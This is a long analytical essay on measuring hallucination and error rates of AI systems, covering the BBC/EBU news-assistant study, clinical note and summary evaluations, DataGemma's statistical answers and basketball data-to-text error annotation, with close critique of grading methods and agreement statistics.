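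The accuracy figure is closer to a hallucination rate, but it measures whether answers are correct rather than whether they are faithful to their sources. For example, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The claim was out of date, but a check against the article might well have passed it. The most useful figure for faithfulness is that 15% of the answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy or misquotation.

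The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says that assistants misrepresent news "45% of the time". That description is hard to defend for true answers that only lacked a link. The EBU's web page for the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is more careful. It reports major accuracy issues in a fifth of answers and mentions hallucinated information only as one example, alongside outdated information.

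Leaving out Gemini would also lower the overall figure from 45% to about 34%. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of significant issues with general accuracy, perhaps partly because some of its answers were short. But it had significant issues with quotes in 20% of the answers that contained them, compared with 12% for all four assistants combined.

The test may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a sourcing claim that was wrong or that the journalists couldn't verify, such as writing "according to RTVE" but linking to another site or giving no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The BBC and EBU suspect that Gemini was responding to the instruction to use the broadcaster's sources. Few ordinary users would add that instruction, so the 76% probably overstates how often they would see such problems.

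### What the journalists know and what they have at stake

Journalists can spot misuse of their own reporting that other graders would miss. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited says the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's journalist called the error unfair to the police and thought it would lead to a complaint. At Radio France, the grader recognised that Gemini had taken a claim about Elon Musk from a satirical radio segment. ZDF's staff knew ChatGPT was wrong to say that their organisation had nothing on the World Cup. Such checking is slow, and some answers took several hours.

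But the graders' employers have an interest in the outcome. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and in the same publication the BBC and EBU call for regulators to act and for more control over how assistants use their content. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 participants, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

This matters because graders must judge what counts as "significant", and because some criteria protect the broadcaster's reputation more than the reader. For example, the German broadcaster ARD objected that Gemini had said that *Tagesschau*, its news programme, considers limiting global warming "crucial". That is a problem for a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality, but it would hardly mislead someone who wanted to know whether climate change can be stopped. None of this shows that any journalist graded unfairly.

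The organisers hid the assistants' names from the graders, which made it harder to favour one. Some graders may still have guessed which assistant they were grading, since Perplexity tended to list many sources and Copilot wrote briefly. Graders who were harsh on AI in general could also still mark every assistant down, because they knew that an assistant had written every answer. The comparison between assistants is therefore more trustworthy than the overall level of the scores.

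After grading, each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right classification, and the central team then made another pass. These checks focused on problems a journalist had already flagged, so they were better suited to removing false positives than to finding problems the journalists had missed. If anything, that would lower the measured rate. The BBC and EBU describe no double-grading and give no agreement figure, whereas the legal study regraded 48 answers.

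The differences between broadcasters suggest that this gap is serious. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, except Finland's Yle, which graded one set of that size in Finnish and another in Swedish. If the true rate of significant issues of any kind had been 45% everywhere, chance would typically have spread the 23 sets from about 36% to 54%. The actual range was more than twice as wide.

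The BBC and EBU give several possible reasons for the differences between broadcasters' results, including how many sources exist in a language, how well assistants handle it, and how journalists applied the scale. Language can't be the whole explanation, because results also differed between broadcasters that graded in English. The BBC found significant issues in 37% of its English answers, including those to its local questions, while DW, the German international broadcaster, reports 53% in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. If every broadcaster had graded a common set of answers as well as its own, the organisers could have distinguished stricter grading from worse answers.

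### Finding an article from an excerpt

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reported an even higher figure in March 2025. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, it found that AI search tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of queries.

The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each. They gave every excerpt to eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, publication date and web address. They graded whether the article, the publisher and the address were right. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%.

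The 60% measures how often these tools fail to identify an article from a piece of its text, not how often they get the news wrong, because none of the queries was a question about the news. An answer with the right article and publisher but a dead link counted as "partially incorrect". Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, so dead links probably explain part of its 94%.

Refusals also affect the ranking, because the researchers didn't count them as incorrect. They wanted tools to decline when they couldn't find the article. This was likely in some cases because some publishers blocked the crawlers that collect web pages for the tools. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often.

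The Tow researchers acknowledge that their design may not reflect typical use. They ran each query only once, although the tools can answer the same query differently each time. Still, the test shows that in early 2025 these tools often invented or misattributed citations when asked to trace a text, which matters to publishers and anyone who relies on the links.

### The missing human baseline

Neither study includes a human baseline, so neither shows whether people would have done better under the same grading. The BBC and EBU could have asked journalists to write short answers to the 30 questions and mixed these in with the assistants' answers. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much of the 45% is due to the assistants and how much to demanding criteria. Strict graders can fault careful human work too, as they did with the BBC journalists' summaries in the 2020 summarisation study.

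The closest thing to a reply is in the conclusion of the BBC and EBU study, which states that all media organisations make occasional errors of this type but have robust processes for finding, admitting and correcting them. That is a good argument for making AI companies correct their errors, but it doesn't help compare error rates, since "occasional" could mean 2% of news items or 20%.

The Tow Center compares the tools it tested with Google, but its researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. Google therefore couldn't fail, and the test can't measure how much better it would do than the tools on excerpts chosen at random.

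### Results since 2025

Neither organisation appears to have repeated its test in 2026. The EBU said in October 2025 that its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the original figures of 45% and 31%.

The best evidence of a trend comes from the BBC, which had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error. Accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which probably made it easier, but it used free versions of three assistants that the BBC had previously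 tested in paid versions.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since begun its own series of tests, in which the graders aren't judging how chatbots handle their own journalism. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, so they could also see whether answers changed. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current or applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country.

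*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the newest large set of figures. In February 2026, the team tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When the team removed the answer options for one day's questions, the best systems scored 11% to 13% lower.

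These results don't show that the assistants have become more accurate since the broadcasters' study. Suzgun and colleagues asked for single facts, whereas the journalists graded whole answers, in which any of several claims could be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, also wrote the questions, though the team took steps to limit any advantage. The team treated the BBC article's answer as the correct one, but in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, the chatbots often relied on English sources that reported different details.

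The team found that over 70% of errors came from failing to retrieve the right source. When chatbots did retrieve it, they almost always extracted the right answer. The researchers also added subtle false premises to the questions, and models that had scored 88% to 96% on questions without them scored 19% to 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

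## Summaries of medical records graded by clinicians

A hospital patient's record can contain hundreds of notes by doctors and nurses, and hospitals have begun using language models to summarise them. Anyone trained to read the record can check whether a summary is faithful to it, but this is slow, so some researchers have software do most of the checking.

Epic, an American medical records software company, has built a summary tool called IP Insights into its product. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated the tool across a seven-hospital health system and reported a hallucination rate of 11.79%. In *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a summary of the preprint, Yesil Science interprets this to mean that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts.

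### What the 12% counts

An automated detector, not a clinician, flagged those hallucinations. It splits each summary into "atomic content units", which are roughly claims, and decides which of them are hallucinated. The team had 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and divided them as follows:

| Purpose | Summaries | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the detector | 30 | 2,012 |
| Comparing it with physicians | 5 | 295 |
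| Measuring the hallucination rate | 671 | 40,452 |

The 11.79% is the share of claims that the detector flagged. The average summary had about 60 claims, and the detector flagged seven of them, so the share of summaries with at least one flagged claim is probably much higher.

"Fabricated" may be too strong a word for a flagged claim. Yesil Science doesn't define hallucination or say what the detector compared the claims with. The source used for comparison could change which claims are flagged, because the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Suppose a summary gives a drug dose from Monday's note, but a doctor changed the dose on Tuesday in a note the tool didn't use. A detector that checks only the notes used would pass the claim, while one that checks the whole record could flag it.

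The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 units, or all but nine. Assuming the other summaries were similar, the true hallucination rate would be about 8.7% if all nine disagreements were false positives, and about 14.8% if all nine were missed hallucinations. But the 295 units came from only five summaries, and claims about the same patient tend to be similarly easy or hard to check, so the sample could easily include none of the records that the detector handles badly. Yesil Science also doesn't report how often physicians agreed with one another, or whether they labelled the units before seeing the detector's labels.

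When the team used the tool to generate 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, although two different summaries can both be faithful. Fewer than half of the clinicians surveyed (45.9%) felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

### Doctors checking notes sentence by sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower rate. GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. They also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements, but the article doesn't report how often the two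 doctors disagreed.

Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 contained a hallucination (1.47%). The most common types were fabrications (82) and negations (56), in which the note denied something relevant from the consultation. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the doctors marked 1,712 as omitted (3.45%).

The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over 18 experiments with 25 notes each, not the rate of any single system. Most of the experiments tested different instructions or workflows. The doctors found 54 hallucinations in one experiment, where GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing the note, and three in another. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison and 25 from an experiment that began with faulty notes.

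The rate for Epic's tool is eight times as high. One study counted claims and the other sentences, but that difference makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the larger unit usually gives the higher rate. In another set of medical summaries, discussed below, sentences contained about 2.2 claims on average. If that held for Asgari and colleagues' notes and each bad sentence had one bad claim, their rate by claim would be 0.67%, and the gap would be nearly eighteenfold. The notes were terse and full of bullet points, so the real ratio was probably lower. Counting hallucinations per document doesn't close the gap either:

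| | Bodanki and colleagues | Asgari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units per document | 60 claims | 29 sentences |
| Hallucinated units per document | 7.1 | 0.42 |
| Hallucination rate | 11.79% | 1.47% |

The choice of unit could still explain part of the gap in another way, because a doctor who reads a whole sentence can overlook one wrong detail, whereas a detector that checks each claim separately has to consider every detail. The labelling software may have made such oversights more likely, since it highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript, and a sentence with a good match can still contain a false detail.

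The tasks also differed. A transcript had about 110 sentences from a single conversation, while Epic's tool summarised a hospital record written by many people over several days. The two studies don't show how much of the gap comes from the tasks, the tools or the labellers.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination. The 1.47% rate is a share of sentences rather than summaries, and that difference could explain nearly all of the gap between the two studies. The 1.47% represents 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes. Those sentences would affect about 35% of the notes if they were distributed independently, and up to 42% if no two were in the same note.

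The studies also defined hallucination differently. Kornblith counted inaccurate summaries of real information separately from hallucinations and found such inaccuracies in 10% of GPT-4's summaries. Asgari and colleagues counted any unsupported sentence as a hallucination.

An average hallucination rate for medicine would mean little because the studies differ so much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool results, partly because the definitions differed.

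### Grading severity

A wrong date for a routine blood test and a wrong drug dose each count as one hallucination. Asgari and colleagues therefore graded errors by the harm they could do, with a procedure adapted from safety assessments of medical devices. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, and the note says "no drug allergies". The grading has four steps:

1. The doctors label the error *major* if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrects it, and *minor* otherwise. The false statement about allergies is major.
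2. The team estimates the likelihood of such an error from its frequency in an experiment's 25 notes. The grades are very low (under 1%), low (up to 10%), medium (10% to 60%), high (above 60%) and very high (over 90%). If the error occurs in two notes, its frequency is 8% and its likelihood is low.
3. The team chooses one of five classes for the consequence: minor, significant, considerable, major or catastrophic. The class depends on the injury and on whether it would affect one patient or several. A severe allergic reaction from which one patient would soon recover is "considerable". One death is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic".
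4. A grid combines the likelihood and the consequence into a level of risk.

"Major" has different meanings in steps 1 and 3. An error that leads a doctor to order an unnecessary test could be major in step 1 but have only minor consequences in step 3.

Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 (44%) were major in the first sense, compared with 286 (16.7%) of the omissions. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists the next steps for colleagues and patients.

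The procedure makes graders consider consequences, but 25 notes are too few for its finer distinctions. One occurrence in 25 is 4%, so an error can only be graded "very low" if it never occurs in the sample. Asgari and colleagues report that new instructions cut major hallucinations by 75%, but the count fell only from four to one, which could easily be chance. Another set of instructions produced no major omissions in 25 notes. Even if 11% of notes written that way had a major omission, about one in twenty samples of this size would contain none.

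The graders also had a stake in the outcome. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting instructions, and two of them scored the consequences. However, the authors published their instructions and reported the changes that made the notes worse.

Kornblith used a harm scale with a maximum of 7. The mean score was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 ("Potential for permanent harm") or more. The low mean suggests that the typical error would do little harm, but it can hide the worst errors, which matter most to a hospital that produces thousands of summaries. Few researchers assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed risks to patients.

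### Omissions

A faithfulness score covers only what a summary contains, so a summary of one true sentence can score perfectly even if it leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. Omissions are dangerous in medicine because a doctor may assume that a patient has no allergies if the summary mentions none. They are also harder to catch than false statements. A doctor can check a suspicious statement against the record, but finding an omission can mean reading the whole record, which a summary is meant to avoid.

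Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that most major errors were omissions:

| Average per note | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. The published rates, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, understate this difference because the omission rate has a much larger denominator, which includes every sentence in the transcript, even greetings and small talk. The notes must have left out more than 3.45% of the clinically relevant sentences, but the article doesn't say how many sentences were relevant.

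Developers can trade hallucinations for omissions, and vice versa. A system that writes down only what it is most sure of will hallucinate less and omit more, just as a system that refuses more questions gives fewer wrong answers. In Asgari and colleagues' study, one change to the instructions reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, so it would have looked like a mistake if the team had measured only hallucinations.

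The trade-off also affects how to read the 11.79% rate for Epic's tool, because that rate doesn't cover the 94% of notes that the tool didn't use. Hospital notes repeat one another, so leaving out 94% of them doesn't mean losing 94% of the information. Some selection may also be unavoidable. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool that could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments), including its own summary, so users chose the notes from a list. But without a count of omissions, nobody can tell whether a tool has left out repeated information or a diagnosis.

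Counting omissions requires a decision about what belongs in a summary, and good clinicians can disagree about that. A specialist taking over a patient's care needs details that would only slow down an emergency doctor. Asgari and colleagues accept that the right amount to leave out depends on the reader and the setting.

### Clinicians' own notes

Some medical studies include a human baseline, which the broadcasters' study of news assistants lacked. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript that GPT-4 was given, and graded both sets of notes in the same way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

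The omission counts only weakly support the article's claim that the best instructions led to error rates below those of humans. The claim relies on an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people. With one of the two best sets of instructions, GPT-4 made 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note. This is only slightly fewer than the human average, and different graders counted the omissions in the two studies.

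*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by physicians and by a model for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. According to the researchers, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, the model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. They suggest that some physicians may have added information that nobody had yet put in the notes. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may therefore be true and useful to the next doctor.

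### Agreement with a colleague and agreement with a consensus

Asking clinicians to rate a whole summary is quicker than having them check each sentence, but such ratings often differ from one clinician to the next, as *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) points out. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, instead built a system that checks a clinical text one statement at a time:

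1. It splits the text into statements, which can be either whole sentences or single claims.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results as facts in a searchable database.
3. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions, along with the date and type of each note.
4. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labels the statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. *Not Supported* means that the facts contradict the statement or support only part of it. *Not Addressed* means that the record doesn't mention it.

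In one example, a summary gives worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact labels the statement Not Supported.

Splitting a summary into claims can itself create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which a heart ultrasound cannot do.

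The team tested the system on the records of 100 intensive care patients. Each patient had two summaries of the hospital stay, one written by a clinician and one by Llama. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the consensus. Other physicians settled the 478 cases in which all three labels differed.

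These are the results for the model's summaries:

| Unit | Clinicians with one another | VeriFact with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

In their abstract, Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. However, one figure is for sentences and the other is for claims. For claims alone, the corresponding figures are almost the same.

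Even if both rates are measured on the same unit, the system agreeing with a consensus of three clinicians more often than two clinicians agree with each other doesn't show that it is better than a clinician. When two clinicians disagree, either could be wrong. A consensus of three has fewer errors, because the other two usually outvote a clinician who makes a mistake. An individual clinician would therefore also agree more often with a consensus than with a colleague.

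A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are only two labels, and each clinician independently chooses the right one with probability *a*. Two clinicians then agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

For sentences, agreement of 84.7% implies that *a* is about 0.917. A majority of three such clinicians would be right 98% of the time, and a fourth clinician would agree with that majority on about 90% of sentences. VeriFact's agreement of 92.7% is slightly better. For claims, the same calculation gives about 93% for the fourth clinician, and VeriFact's agreement of 88.8% is worse.

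These are only rough estimates, because some statements are hard for everyone and clinicians' errors are therefore not independent. VeriFact's figures are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of many configurations, chosen using the same labels used to evaluate it. The team has released the individual labels, so other researchers could compare each clinician directly with a consensus of the other clinicians.

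Here too, the high overall agreement comes mostly from statements without errors. Among claims that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported, agreement was only 34.0%. When only two of the three clinicians choose the same label, one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%, so 34.0% is about what we would expect if nearly every such claim had split the clinicians two to one.

This is a serious problem for measuring a hallucination rate, because the disputed statements determine it. A system can match the consensus on 90% of statements mainly by recognising the supported ones. When it matches the consensus on a disputed statement, it has reproduced the majority vote of three clinicians, and another three might have voted differently.

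Clinicians agreed even less about the summaries written by people, agreeing on 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences. The people who wrote them had talked to patients and seen notes that the database lacks, so many of their statements had no support in the available record. VeriFact often labelled these statements Not Supported when the consensus was Not Addressed. When the team merged the two labels, VeriFact agreed with the consensus on 79.2% of claims. Chung and colleagues warn that its performance could fall towards that level if clinicians edit a model's draft and add what they know.

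VeriFact doesn't check for omissions, and it treats everything in the record as true. Records contain misdiagnoses and outdated information that clinicians copied from one note to the next, and an error can remain in old notes after someone corrects it in a new one. If VeriFact retrieves the old notes, it could give the label Supported to a summary that repeats the error.

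## Answers drawn from statistics, tables and databases

To check a statistic, a grader has to decide which figure in a table to compare it with. After that, the check may be easier than for a sentence in a medical summary, because the statistic either matches the figure or doesn't. In September 2024, Google published DataGemma, a set of experimental models that draw on Data Commons, its free collection of public statistics from census bureaus, health agencies, the United Nations and others. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 58% of the statistics were accurate in a test of one way of connecting the models to the data, and about 99% in a different test of another way.

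### Two tests of factual accuracy

In *retrieval interleaved generation* (RIG), a model writes an answer from memory and adds a question for Data Commons next to each statistic. If it writes that California has 39 million people, for example, it also writes a question about California's population. Software identifies the place and the statistic in the question, fits them to a query template and fetches a figure, which the user sees beside the model's own. Google trained two versions of its Gemma model to do this, one with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 27 billion (27B).

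In the second method, which the paper calls retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the trained model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, and the same kind of software fetches a table for each. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes the answer from the tables.

The team wrote 101 test questions. For RIG, graders checked whether each figure was right for the user's question, consulting the websites of statistical agencies when needed.

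| Share of statistics | RIG, 7B | RIG, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| Number of statistics | 366 | 114 |

These categories don't cover 7.1% and 7.0% of the statistics. The model wrote an irrelevant question for the same percentages, so the graders probably didn't rate the figures in those cases.

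When Data Commons lacked the right statistic, the software often returned a related one, so a wrong figure doesn't necessarily mean that Data Commons contains an error. For example, Norway's unemployment rate may be accurate, but it is the wrong answer to a question about Oslo. The RIG test therefore measures whether the figures correctly answer the question.

For RAG, graders compared the figures in each answer with the retrieved tables. They judged 98.6% of 210 figures accurate with the 9B version of the question-writing model, and 98.9% of 190 with the 27B version. This comparison tests faithfulness to the retrieved tables, so if RAG retrieved the wrong table, an answer that copied its figures exactly would still pass.

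The paper calls both measures "factual accuracy", but the difference between 58% and 99% doesn't show that RAG's answers are more often true. The paper's comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro has the same problem. Without Data Commons, Gemini got 39% of 28 figures right, but it had no retrieved table, so the graders must have compared its figures with something else.

### Conclusions drawn from the figures

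The graders also assessed the conclusions that Gemini drew from the tables, such as which of two places had the higher rate. They marked a conclusion *incorrect* if, for instance, it left a country out of the top five, and *unsubstantiated* if the data didn't support it. One unsubstantiated conclusion was that a median age of 35 indicates a large population of young professionals and families. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

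| Conclusions | RAG, 9B | RAG, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 59 (71.9%) | 94 (76.4%) |
| Incorrect | 5 (6.1%) | 24 (19.5%) |
| Unsubstantiated | 18 (22.0%) | 5 (4.1%) |

The two versions have similar overall failure rates, 28% and 24%, but differ in how they fail. The 27B version reaches incorrect conclusions three times as often as the other version, but unsubstantiated ones only a fifth as often. Which version appears to hallucinate more therefore depends on which kind of failure is counted as hallucination.

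The size of the question-writing model is unlikely to be a direct cause, because Gemini wrote the final answers in both versions. The smaller models could affect Gemini's conclusions only through the tables their questions retrieved. Perhaps the 27B model's questions retrieved more tables that led Gemini to rank items, and rankings are easy to get plainly wrong. A few answers with long, faulty rankings could also account for many of the 24 incorrect conclusions.

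The other possibility is that the graders distinguished between the two labels differently for each version. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't discuss the reversal. If two people had graded the same conclusions, their disagreements would have shown whether the labels were hard to tell apart.

If figures and conclusions both count as claims, about 9% of the 9B version's claims and 10% of the 27B version's failed the graders' checks. The 99% therefore accurately describes how well Gemini copied numbers, but not how faithful its answers were.

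### Coverage and graders

Only 24 of the 101 answers from the 9B version and 29 from the 27B version used statistics from Data Commons. Five of the questions were outside the system's scope, including a request for a haiku, but most of the failures to use statistics had other causes. The 9B model most often failed because it wrote incomplete or incorrect questions for Data Commons (40% of its failures), and the 27B model because data was missing (43%).

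The 210 figures in the 9B version came from 24 answers, nearly nine per answer. Three figures were wrong, so up to three of the 24 answers (13%) contained a wrong figure.

Coverage is less clear for RIG. According to the paper's text, Data Commons returned a statistic for 23% to 24% of the models' questions, but the counts in the paper's tables imply 46% for the 7B model (366 of 793) and 28% for the 27B model (114 of 407).

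The paper is also unclear about who graded the answers. Its discussion of limitations attributes most of the grading to the team that wrote the paper, but a later passage describes the RIG graders as people familiar with Data Commons who were neither authors nor direct members of the team. Both could be true if team members graded the RAG answers. The paper reports no measure of agreement between graders.

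Another group of raters, unconnected with the project, compared RIG's answers with those of the original Gemma models. They preferred RIG's answers in 62% of cases for the 7B model and 76% for the 27B model, even though about four in ten of the retrieved statistics were wrong. User preference is therefore a poor substitute for checking the numbers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that people simply prefer answers that contain statistics.

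### Marking errors in basketball reports

Checking only the figures in a longer text would miss many errors. A report on a basketball game can name the wrong player or describe a losing team as dominant without getting any number wrong. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a procedure for finding all such errors. Thomson and Reiter tested it on 21 basketball stories, averaging 289 words, that three language systems had written from tables of scores.

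1. Candidates mark the errors in a story that the researchers have already checked. Those who find at least 70% of the known errors qualify. Of 18 people who tried, four qualified and three took the job.
2. Three annotators separately mark every error in each story, assign it to a category and supply a correction.
3. The researchers combine the three versions. They fix departures from the instructions and settle the remaining disagreements by majority.

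The annotators found 418 errors, including 21 for which no category won a majority.

| Category | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 59 points for a team that scored 46 | 184 |
| Name (including weekdays) | Monday, for a game on Wednesday | 105 |
| Word | "out-scored", for a team that was behind | 80 |
| Context | a player's points listed in a way that implies he played for the other team | 19 |
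| Not checkable | a player's average at that point in the season | 6 |
| Other | any other mistake | 3 |

Thomson and Reiter's annotators check whether a statement is true, even if it isn't in the system's data. Some systems made up a team's next opponent, which wasn't in their data, and the annotators didn't count this as an error if the guess happened to be right. Thomson and Reiter think checking for truth is closer to what readers want. It is also easier for annotators who know basketball, because they can use any website and don't have to work out which facts each system had.

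Annotators also need a rule for counting errors in a sentence that can be corrected in several ways. Suppose a story says that Ann had 30 points and 6 rebounds, when those were Bea's figures. The sentence has one error if the annotator changes the name and two if the annotator changes the numbers. Annotators are told to choose the correction with the fewest errors, but it can be hard to find. In a later set of stories, two annotators found seven errors in one sentence and a third found nine, because they had different players in mind.

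Fleiss' kappa for the error categories was 0.79, but Thomson and Reiter had already corrected annotations that broke the rules, so agreement on the original annotations was probably lower. All three annotators agreed on 237 of the 418 errors (57%), but on only 29 of the 80 word errors. In 117 cases one annotator had marked nothing, which Thomson and Reiter say was usually because that annotator had overlooked a real error. An annotator working alone would therefore have missed about 9% of these errors on average.

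The procedure costs about $30 per story in payments and fees, plus half an hour of a researcher's time. That is too expensive for routine testing, but the results can be used to check cheaper methods. Thomson and Reiter first checked an existing automatic metric, which extracts facts from a story and compares them with the table. The metric had given systems scores above 90% in earlier studies, but it found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it couldn't detect the other categories.

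### Automatic methods in the shared task

Thomson and Reiter then invited other researchers to do better. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) reports the results on 30 new stories with 622 errors. *Recall* is the share of these errors that a method found, and *precision* is the share of its flags that were real errors. Recall divided by precision is roughly the number of flags per error in the stories.

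| Method | Recall | Precision | Flags per real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, software and one person | 84% | 88% | 0.96 |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% | 0.91 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% | 1.06 |
| Laval University, software only | 50% | 33% | 1.51 |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% | 0.26 |

The Japanese institute's software missed nearly half of the errors, and about half of its flags were false. The misses and false flags happened to cancel out, so the software would have estimated the total number of errors to within about 6%. On stories with fewer errors, the false flags could make the estimate far too high.

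No automatic method found any context errors, and all of them missed the same 84 errors (14%). Only 27 of these were simple mistakes, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, such as a story that described one team as "out-scoring" the other 28–28. Fourteen came from phrases like "the only other player to reach double figures", which a checker can verify only by looking at every player and the rest of the story. Thomson and Reiter warned that such errors could become a larger share of the total as systems learned to avoid the simple ones.

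### Language models as error markers

The systems in those studies predate today's language models. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, applied an adapted version of the procedure to summaries of 30 basketball games by Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model received the record of every play in three formats. The format made a large difference:

| Errors per 100 words | Llama | Qwen |
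|---|---|---|
| Unstructured text | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table with one row per play | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON, a format that labels every item | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Llama made more than three times as many errors with unstructured text as with JSON. An error rate measured on one company's neatly labelled data may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's error rate on another company's data.

People still marked the errors, taking 30 to 60 minutes per summary. One author marked all 180 summaries, and a second annotator marked nine of them. Between them, they found 188 errors in those nine, of which both found 151 (80%). Most of the 188 were number errors, on which they agreed 96% of the time. They agreed on only 57% of all other errors. Agreement was lowest, at 31%, for subjective wording such as "pivotal moment".

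Sundararajan and colleagues added a category for subjective wording and changed how unsupported additions were treated. They marked a phrase such as "third straight victory" as not checkable if it wasn't in the game's data, even if other sources could confirm it. This brings the definition closer to faithfulness. They left using a language model as judge to future work.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn data into short texts, including weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test marked the errors in 1,200 texts, and six language models marked the same texts. The error categories included contradictions of the data, claims that the data couldn't confirm, and misleading statements.

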